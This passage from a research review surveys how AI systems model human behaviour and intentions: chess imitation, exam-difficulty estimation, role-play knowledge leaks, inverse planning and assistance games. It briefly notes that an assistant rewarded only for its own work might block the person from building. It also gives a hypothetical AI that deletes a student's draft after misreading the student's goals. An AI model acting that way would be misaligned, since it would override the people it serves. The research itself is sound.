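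The number of parameters is a rough guide to the length of description a system needs. A version of Maia-3 with five million parameters matched 55.4% of human moves, while the Leela network that Monroe and colleagues tested has 191 million. This suggests that a good model of human play can be fairly small, but the comparison is loose because larger networks are better at both predicting human moves and playing well. Monroe and colleagues used the same basic design for both networks. The design predicted human moves better and also added over 100 rating points to Leela's playing strength, so in chess at least, progress on one task need not hinder progress on the other.

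### Whether a model of a weak player contains a stronger one

Maia-2 might predict a beginner's blunder because it, like the beginner, does not detect the danger, or because it represents the danger and still predicts that the beginner will overlook it. To distinguish these explanations, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low rating settings and the best move at high ones.

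Researchers trained linear probes to detect 172 chess concepts in Maia-2's internal vectors, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the player rating Maia-2 was set to imitate. So when Maia-2 predicted that a beginner would ignore a threat, it still represented that threat internally.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a move. At ratings below 1200, the share of positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. To check whether the new layer had simply learned to correct the low-rating states it was trained on, they trained another version using only states from the highest rating setting and applied it to the lowest. It still chose the best move 80.0% of the time. The network therefore had most of what it needed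 to find the best move even while it was predicting a blunder.

This is good evidence that predicting a person involves solving the problem and also knowing how the person will fail at it. But Maia-2 has to predict players of every rating, so it would need to learn about threats anyway. One of the original Maia networks, which learned only from players rated around 1100, might represent much less. The 172 concepts can also all be read from the current board, so the experiment doesn't show whether Maia-2 represents a threat several moves ahead when it predicts that a beginner will miss it. Jiao and colleagues caution that language models may not work the same way.

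### Which exam questions students find hard

Maia learned from millions of human mistakes, but people usually ask language models to anticipate mistakes without such training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models how difficult exam questions would be for students. They used four sets of questions whose difficulty was known from real students' results: 667 from the US medical licensing exam, 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, 1,338 from the reading and writing part of the SAT (a US college admission test) and 1,385 from its maths part. Each question came with its correct answer, so the models did not have to solve it.

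Li and colleagues compared the models' ratings with the students' results using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the questions in the same order of difficulty and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.28 across all models and exams. GPT-4.1 did best, with 0.44.

GPT-5 was the best of the 21 models at answering the questions, getting about 95% right, but it averaged only 0.34 at judging their difficulty. On SAT maths it scored 0.25, while GPT-3.5, a much weaker and older model, scored 0.40. But GPT-5's ratings were the most accurate of all on the medical exam, at 0.36. The weakest solvers, two Llama 2 models, were also among the worst judges of difficulty, at 0.04 and 0.10. Getting better at solving questions therefore seems to help a model judge their difficulty up to a point, and then to help little or not at all.

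A model could perhaps judge difficulty from its own errors. To test this, Li and colleagues treated the 21 models as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and assumes that

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If their ability is 2 higher than the difficulty, the chance is 88%. Fitting this formula to the record of which models got which questions right gives an estimate of how difficult each question is *for machines*.

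This machine difficulty was a poor guide to student difficulty, with correlations from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.39 on SAT maths. Li and colleagues describe these correlations as worse than those for the models' explicit ratings, which is true of the better models, but the average model's ratings were about as poor. One reason for the weak correlations is that the models make too few errors to learn from. Of the medical exam questions in the hardest third for students, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. On the other three exams, the figure was between 22% and 32%.

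The models did not judge their own limits well either. GPT-5 rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it answered correctly 67% of the time. The average model did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and colleagues also told the models to answer as a weak student would. This usually changed their scores by less than one percentage point, and sometimes raised them. GPT-4.1's score on the medical exam, for example, rose from 89.5% to 90.6%. The researchers deliberately said little about weak students and gave no examples of their errors. The result shows that these models don't imitate weak students when simply told to, but more detailed instructions might work better.

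Averaging ratings over several personas worked better. Li and colleagues had each model rate the questions with no persona and then as a weak, an average and a strong student. Averaging these ratings raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, and the mean for all models from 0.28 to 0.35. They think this works by cancelling out noise, since single personas helped in some cases and hurt in others. Averaging several ratings from the plain prompt would show whether the personas add anything.

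In the exam study, models that had not been trained on students' answers were clearly less accurate at predicting which questions people find hard than at answering them, even allowing for noise in the students' results. But the newest model it tested, GPT-5, is now well over a year old.

### Playing a character who knows less

To imitate a weak student, a model has to know what such a student gets wrong and avoid using the right answer. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests only the second requirement, by telling the model exactly what a character cannot know. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, within earshot of a character who speaks no Spanish. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics were talking about. The model playing the character receives the Spanish sentence and a list of the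 languages the character knows.

A reply that mentions the warehouse might be a lucky guess, so each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counts how often replies name the hidden object or place from their own scene and subtracts how often they name those from the twin. The difference, which can be called the leak, is zero if the model is only guessing and 100 points if every reply reveals the hidden fact.

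Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the leak averaged 67 points for speech the character could not understand and 72 points for speech it could not hear. When a conversation was marked as inaudible, one model described it as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". Hidden facts also influenced what characters did. When four of the models had to choose which of two places a character would search, changing the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

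When asked separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where they got this right, the leak was still 68 points. Gu and colleagues found the same gap between stating a belief and using it with SimpleToM, and this result shows it in free conversation.

The leading proprietary models have mostly overcome the problem. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most one point in the main tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. They still passed on what the character *could* understand in about 99% of cases, so they were not simply withholding everything. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leaked 26 points when it had only the list of languages, though this fell to 3 points at a higher reasoning effort.

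Longer reasoning reduced the leak much less in the open models. On average, it did not change the leak for speech the character could not understand, and it reduced the leak for unheard speech by only 8.5 points. Nearly all of that reduction came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, whose leak fell from 73 to 18 points.

Larger models were not reliably better. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the leak grew from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points at nine billion. The smallest model may leak less because it understands less of the foreign speech. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a very large open model, also leaked 71 points. The difference between the open and proprietary models probably comes from how developers trained them, although Zhang's experiments cannot show which part of the training matters.

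Leakage also depended on details of the prompt that should not matter. Gemma-4-31B's leakage rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only how the prompt laid out the scene information. Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 9 to 68 points when only the description of the character changed. Four changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below one point. A model that does not leak a character's secrets in one test may therefore leak them in an application that formats the same information differently.

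Zhang suggests that the habit comes from fiction, where writers often translate foreign speech for the reader and mention things the characters did not notice. When asked to write the character's line as the scene's author, the models did leak nearly as much as in role-play on the same prompts, with 76 and 81 points compared with 82 and 87.

Keeping the hidden fact out of the prompt was the most reliable remedy. Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." This cut the open models' average leak from 61 points to zero, and the models still used permitted information as before. The method requires a system that already tracks what the character can perceive, as a game usually does. When the models instead had to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list, the leak fell by about 65%, because some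 models put the hidden facts on the list.

Filtering a prompt can remove a Spanish sentence, but it can't make a model answer like a weak student, because the model's knowledge of medicine or algebra is spread through its parameters.

### Getting models to make human mistakes

The most direct approach is to train a model on what people chose, as Maia's designers did for chess. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues applied this approach much more widely with Centaur. They made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the original Llama model did and, in nearly all the experiments, better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for the task.

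Critics questioned whether Centaur captures how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the original questions with an instruction to choose a particular option, and found that Centaur often still gave the answers that suited the original questions. Both objections suggest that Centaur partly relies on patterns in its data and doesn't follow the task as a person would. This matters little for predicting choices in familiar experiments, but more for predicting or explaining how people would behave in a new situation.

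Another approach is to use a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not been trained as an assistant. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that assistant training gives a model one consistent, helpful voice, which makes it poor at imitating people. In their tests, base models wrote more humanlike and more varied contributions to conversations than the assistants built from them.

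Base models sometimes drift off topic or stop pursuing the goal of the person they are imitating. Kang and colleagues therefore combine two models in a "tandem". The base model writes several possible replies, and an assistant model picks one but cannot edit it. The tandem kept nearly all of the base model's variety. It also came closer than either kind of model alone to the order in which people make requests, give information and so on in a conversation.

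Neither kind of model is good at imitating human ignorance. According to Kang and colleagues, base models reproduce many typical human errors and false beliefs, but usually less often than people do. They propose having the supervising model estimate the probability that a person with a given background would know a certain fact. The supervisor would then let the base model use the fact with that probability, and otherwise tell it to try again without the fact. This would replace the general instruction "act like a weak student" with specific judgements about what the student knows. They are still exploring the idea, and it depends on the supervisor being able to make those estimates, which the exam study gives some reason to doubt.

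A simpler method is to let the model express uncertainty. In *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) wanted to simulate how much readers learn from science news. They had 30 undergraduates answer questions on 30 research topics before and after reading about them, then tried to get a language model to give similar answers. When the model simply answered the questions, it got far more right than the students and never gave "I don't know" as an answer.

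Soós and colleagues then added features one at a time and measured how much the model's overall mix of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers differed from the students' mix. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It started at 4.95. Giving the model a range of student personas lowered it only to 4.90, and making it answer from a short memory of the text lowered it to 4.61. Adding "I do not know" as an option lowered it to 0.38. Finally, they had the model state a probability for every option and drew the answer at random according to those probabilities, which lowered it to 0.02.

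The fit was much worse for individual questions, where the mismatch was still 1.93. Soós and colleagues had also tuned the simulator to the students' overall results, so a close match on those is not surprising. The simulated readers got about as many questions wrong as the students did, but often different ones. Weakened versions of Stockfish similarly lose about as often as a weak player but make different mistakes. To help a particular person, an assistant usually needs to know which mistake they will make.

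A rough simulation may still be useful for comparing texts. Soós and colleagues used their simulated readers to choose training examples for a model that writes science news. People who read the model's articles achieved 78% of their possible improvement, compared with 72% for people who read articles from the best competing generator. The simulated readers may not account for all of this difference, because the competing generator had not been trained on selected examples of any kind.

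## Inferring what a person wants from imperfect behaviour

Researchers can label a chess move as a blunder because they know the player is trying to win. An assistant watching a programmer usually doesn't know the programmer's goal, so it has to infer the goal from behaviour that may contain mistakes. But it can't tell what counts as a mistake until it has some idea of the goal.

### Inverse planning

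Inverse planning means inferring a person's goal from their actions, the reverse of choosing actions to reach a goal. The observer assumes a rule for how people with a given goal choose their actions, then works out which goals would make the observed actions likely. AI researchers usually call this inverse reinforcement learning. They represent the goal as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation.

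The most common assumption about how people choose is the Boltzmann rule, also called noisy rationality. It makes better actions more probable without ruling out worse ones:

P(a) = e^(β × Q(a)) / [sum of e^(β × Q(b)) over every available action b]

Q(a) measures how well action a serves the person's goal, including its later consequences. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. When β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

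Suppose the programmer reads the sales file with an old library, although a newer one would be much faster. If they want speed, the newer library is worth 3 points to them and the old one 1. If they care more about the old library's clear error messages, the values are reversed. With β set to 1, a programmer who wants speed picks the old library with probability e^1 / (e^1 + e^3), or about 12%. One who prefers clear messages picks it about 88% of the time. If the assistant initially believed there was an 80% chance that the programmer wants speed, seeing this choice lowers that probability to about 35%.

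That calculation assumes the programmer knows both libraries. If only half of programmers have heard of the newer one, the assistant has four possibilities to consider:

| The programmer | Probability before | Chance of picking the old library | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants speed, knows both libraries | 40% | 12% | 7% |
| Wants speed, knows only the old one | 40% | 100% | 63% |
| Prefers clear messages, knows both | 10% | 88% | 14% |
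| Prefers clear messages, knows only the old one | 10% | 100% | 16% |

The probability that the programmer wants speed is now 70%, so the same choice supports opposite conclusions depending on whether the human model allows for the programmer not knowing about the newer library. More observations of the same kind don't settle the matter. If the programmer picks the old library in five separate projects, the model that doesn't allow for ignorance gives a 99.98% probability that they prefer it, while the model that does gives a 72% probability that they want speed. The assistant would learn more by mentioning the newer library. If the programmer switched to it after that first project, the probability that they want speed would rise from 70% to 95%.

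Researchers still use the Boltzmann rule to simulate people. *MindZero* (2026), for example, tests a helper alongside a simulated person who follows the rule but takes a random action 15% of the time. This simulated person makes random mistakes but has no systematic biases.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

The library example was manageable because it allowed only two goals and one kind of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without such restrictions. They described a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a "planner". The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair fits if its planner, given its reward function, produces exactly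 what the person does.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner so that the two fit the observed behaviour, because a planner can output that behaviour whatever the reward function is. The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's main cases to the programmer.

| Explanation | What the programmer wants | How the programmer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fast code | Picks the fastest library they know |
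| Indifferent | Nothing | Would act the same way whatever they wanted |
| Perfectly rational | To make exactly the choices they make | Always picks the best option |
| Perfectly anti-rational | To avoid exactly the choices they make | Always picks the worst option |
| Ordinary, reversed | Slow code | Picks whichever known library serves that goal worst |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, but the right help depends on which one is true. An assistant that accepted the perfectly rational explanation would keep using the old library, and one that accepted the anti-rational explanation would slow the code down on purpose. Asking the programmer does not solve the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational programmer who wanted slow code would say they wanted it fast.

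When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent, perfectly rational and perfectly anti-rational explanations add only a few lines of program to the behaviour, so they are among the simplest available. A realistic explanation has to add much more, such as how far an irrelevant number sways the price people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

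The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and support this with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. The reversed explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture, because putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

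An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People evidently share many of these, because they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. A language model could learn them from text in which people explain one another's behaviour, but treating those explanations as correct is itself a normative assumption.

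Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by considering the easiest version of the problem, in which an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. In his view, finding a reasonable approximation to what the person wants would still be an open problem. The AI could use the table to predict the person perfectly, but that would only let it copy them, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it needs to know which parts of their behaviour to discard, and it can't learn that by predicting them more accurately. Christiano therefore regards modelling people's errors as the main part of the problem.

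He accepts that simple error models work in narrow areas where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also concedes that cognitive science might eventually show the question to be badly defined, because a human brain may have no single goal.

### Learning people's biases

If no one can list every human bias, an AI might learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The Boltzmann rule gives no way to tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead an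 AI. If it assumed that the student overvalued immediate rewards, it might conclude that they enjoy writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. Given a map and the rewards on it, the network predicted the route a person would take. They could then infer a person's rewards by adjusting them until the predicted route matched the observed one. To get round the identification problem, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the AI knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

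Tests of the method used simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the errors this introduced far outweighed the benefit. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. Today's networks are much more capable, so this drawback may have shrunk, but the method would still need the extra assumptions.

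In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), some biases made inferences about a person's goals less accurate and others made them more accurate, provided the observer knew which bias the person had. Wrongly assuming that the person followed the Boltzmann rule reduced accuracy far more than the biases themselves did. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. An observer using the Boltzmann rule concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to them as the better one.

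### How much damage a slightly wrong model does

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that in the worst case they cause large ones. When the available actions form a continuous range, the model can match a person's behaviour arbitrarily closely and the inferred goal can still have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

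In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Their goal is also a number between 0 and 1, and the higher it is, the more they favour high numbers. An observer sees them choose 0.7. The person follows the observer's model exactly, except that when their goal is below 0.001, they are strongly drawn to a minute interval around 0.7. The interval is so narrow that the model is almost perfect overall. But the choice of 0.7 is strong evidence of a goal below 0.001, and an observer using the model would infer a high goal instead.

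Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the observed actions. They also proved a reassuring result that holds under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for one option makes another option less attractive, raising it further must not make that other option attractive again. When both the person and the model meet this condition,

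average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence of the model from the person

The divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters, and is again zero for a perfect match. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed goal moves away from the best-fitting one. If the condition holds, halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

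Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which the guarantee's condition fails. They also assumed that enough knowledge of how the person chooses would identify the goal uniquely, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. For two biases, short-sightedness and a false picture of how the world works, they showed that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the bias. But the multiplier becomes very large when people plan far ahead, so the limit is of little use for long-term goals.

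In experiments by Hong and colleagues, better models of how people play a game led to better inferences about their goal. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then inferred the pad's position from the network's play. A model that assumed near-perfect play did worst, and the error fell steadily as they made the model more like the human players. This is encouraging, although the goal was a single number and the "person" was a network that blended ten people's play.

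### Assistance games

Inverse planning assumes the AI only observes, but an assistant can also ask questions, act and watch how the person responds. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", and Fern and colleagues had proposed a similar model in 2014. Researchers now call such models assistance games. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the current situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ is the goal, which only the person knows. The assistant tries to maximise the total reward it expects, averaged over the goals it considers possible.

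Under this arrangement, the assistant has a reason to ask about the newer library if the answer would improve what it does next. It has no reason to make bad work look good, because its reward depends on the goal and not on the person's approval. But it learns about the goal through a model of how people with different goals behave, and a mistake in that model can leave the person unable to correct the assistant.

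Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how this can happen with four building blocks. Two are already stacked. The person places the third, and a robot places the fourth. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone who wants A must put their block at the side, and someone who wants B does so half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for A, then after seeing a block placed at the side it becomes

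P(A | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 20%, this is only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person puts their block on top instead, they have already spoiled A. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants A can't get it, however carefully they choose.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the person's action as a deliberate signal. Someone who wants B can make that clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the person wants A. The researchers prove that, in a class of games where the person loses nothing by signalling, one action is enough for this reading to remove all doubt about what the person wants. A person who knows the convention can then build either shape.

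However, the solution also assumes that people are trying to signal what they want. Suppose again that 20% of people want A, but that nobody is trying to signal. The original robot builds the right shape 80% of the time, because it always builds B. The signal-reading robot is right only 60% of the time, because half of those who want B put their block at the side and end up with A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of objection by arguing that signal-reading robots still give people more control over the outcome. That is true of people who learn the convention, but the study did not test the robot with real people.

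### AssistanceZero

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, partly because the calculations become very hard as the number grows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, helped by an assistant that can't see the blueprint. The pair gains one point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses one for each incorrect one.

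Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model to simulate a person while training an assistant, and they compared eight. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, one of them with a method that approximates the Boltzmann rule. Three learned to imitate human players from 18 recorded sessions with five people. The other three combined imitation with planning ahead. The table shows both reward maximisers, one model trained only to imitate, and one that also plans. Prediction error is higher when a model assigned lower probability to the moves people made when building alone.

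| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, close to the Boltzmann rule | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser with planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers built much faster than people and predicted their behaviour badly. The pure imitator predicted individual moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Adding planning to the imitator brought its progress close to that of real people and barely reduced its predictive accuracy. Assistants trained with these combined models also tended to work best when paired with other simulated people.

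A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed to produce a useful assistant. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the hidden house were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then rewarded it only for the blocks it placed itself, although they warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the person from building and do the work itself. Even with this and other changes, it built at most 7% of the house.

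AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to compare possible actions. In the same test it built 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of chatbot training. One learned to predict human building moves, and another also learned to imitate a human assistant. Working with the best simulated person, these assistants built 2% and 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero. The researchers did not test the later stage of chatbot training, in which people rate a model's answers.

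Real participants then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several praised how it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed the others like them.

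This is good evidence that a human model built from a few hours of play can be accurate enough to help real people. It doesn't solve the identification problem, because the researchers gave every player a blueprint and so knew what each one wanted. No one has that kind of information about what a programmer wants from a codebase, let alone a career. Shah and colleagues also relied on known goals for some of the tasks they gave their system.

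### Asking, acting and being corrected

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested turning conversations with language models into assistance games, with messages as the actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that does this without further training. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weighs how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its work. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

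Suppose the programmer with the old library gains 1 from the right choice of library and 0 from the wrong one. An assistant that is 70% sure the programmer wants speed can expect a gain of 0.7 if it switches to the newer library straight away. If a question would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile as long as the interruption reduces the programmer's gain by less than 0.3. But if the programmer could undo a wrong switch with a loss of 0.1, switching first would lose only 0.03 on average, and asking would be worthwhile only if the interruption caused a smaller loss than that.

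Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method that sought less clarification overall when users could correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions at higher effort settings, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to one interpretation of the request.

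The users in both tests were language models. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but that doesn't show how real people would respond to the questions. Kang and colleagues found that models trained as assistants imitate people poorly. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that these models' messages tend to be too predictable and cooperative. An assistant may therefore predict clearer answers than its users will give.

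Even with a perfect model of the person, an assistant would face a hard calculation. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who interact many times and must learn to understand each other. Each action by the person earns reward and gives the assistant a clue, but the action that earns the most may not give the clearest clue. They found efficient methods that, over time, earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned, though these methods require the person to follow an algorithm too. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

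### Where the difficulty lies

The Minecraft experiments allow a rough comparison between doing a task and working out what someone wants done. When given the blueprint, PPO learned to finish 99% of a house within ten minutes. When trained as an assistant without the blueprint, it contributed at most 7%. Part of that gap arises because PPO learns poorly from noisy rewards, but AssistanceZero, which was designed for the problem, still built only about a quarter of the house.

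When the right answer depends on what a person wants, an assistant needs a model of how wants lead to words and actions, because it can learn what the person wants only through such a model. A chess system, by contrast, can find the best move without representing anyone's reasoning. Suppose a user chose an old library because they didn't know about a newer one. If the assistant mistakes this ignorance for a preference, it will keep the old library and optimise the code around it, however much it knows about libraries.

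## Predicting the user's reply during joint work

An assistant that knows exactly what a person wants can still work badly with them if it fails to anticipate what they will do next. The cooking game Overcooked isolates this difficulty because both players know the goal, unlike in an assistance game, and they lose points when one misjudges the other's next move.

### Skilled agents with human partners

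Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it on a plate. Each soup they serve earns both of them 20 points. Some of the AI agents learned by playing with copies of themselves, a method that had already produced programs able to beat human experts at Go.

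Carroll and colleagues argued that this method suits competition better than cooperation. A program that expects perfect play gains when an opponent makes a mistake but loses when a partner does. In their example, an agent turns left because a good partner would then secure a shared reward of 8, but the partner chooses badly and they both get 1.

To train an agent for human partners, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games that people played together in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained a new agent with this human model as its partner. For testing, they trained a second imitation on held-back games to stand in for a human. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but far worse with the stand-in. The agent that had trained with the human model scored much higher with the stand-in than they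 did. It also scored higher than the human model did with the same partner, so predicting how people play was more useful than imitating them.

Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-trained agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest the advantage was smaller because people learned to work around the self-trained agents' habits, which the imitation human could not do. In one kitchen with two pots, a self-trained agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, these agents kept walking into the person until the person gave way.

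The human model was crude, and training with it helped less in the two kitchens where it imitated people worst. Any erratic partner might have made the agent more adaptable, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, because agents that trained with a varied group of other agents also had trouble working with people. But that group contained only agents that had learned from one another.

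Later work tried to widen the range of training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) showed that the imitation models miss some of the ways humans play, so tests against them are incomplete. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combined a small amount of human data with simulated players. That study and *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) both tested their agents with real people.

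### Drafting against a predicted reply

In a conversation, the user pays for an assistant's misjudgement by reading a flawed answer and explaining what is wrong with it. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, train an assistant to predict that explanation and act on it before the user sees anything. In each round, the assistant works as follows:

1. It writes a short plan and chooses to ask a question, draft an answer, or commit to the last draft the user saw, which ends the conversation.
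2. If it chooses to draft, it writes a complete answer but keeps it hidden.
3. It writes the reply it expects the user to give.
4. A fixed set of rules labels this predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied. If it is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times. It then shows the latest draft.

An assistant that foresaw the programmer's complaint about 32 March, for instance, could add the printout of days before showing the fix.

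To learn this, the assistant needs examples of how users would have replied to drafts they never saw. Zeng and colleagues get these replies from a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. After each conversation, they show the simulator the discarded drafts and record its reply to each one. The assistant learns to predict these replies, along with the simulator's reply to the draft it saw during the conversation.

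The assistant learns the task itself through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It has several conversations about the same task, and training makes the choices in the better ones more likely. A conversation's score is its result on the task minus a small penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

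total loss = GRPO loss + η × λ × prediction loss

The prediction loss falls as the assistant gives a higher probability to the words of the user's reply. The weight λ is fixed at 0.1. The factor η is at most 1, and it shrinks whenever the prediction term would otherwise affect the model more than half as strongly as the GRPO term. Zeng and colleagues added this limit because prediction gives feedback on every word, whereas GRPO gives one score for a whole conversation.

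They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the larger Qwen3-32B playing the user. The table shows the percentage of competition maths problems solved, the percentage of tests the code passed, and the overlap in wording (0 to 100) between the finished document and the article the user had in mind.

| Version of the assistant | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
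| GRPO only | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| GRPO and the drafting loop, no prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

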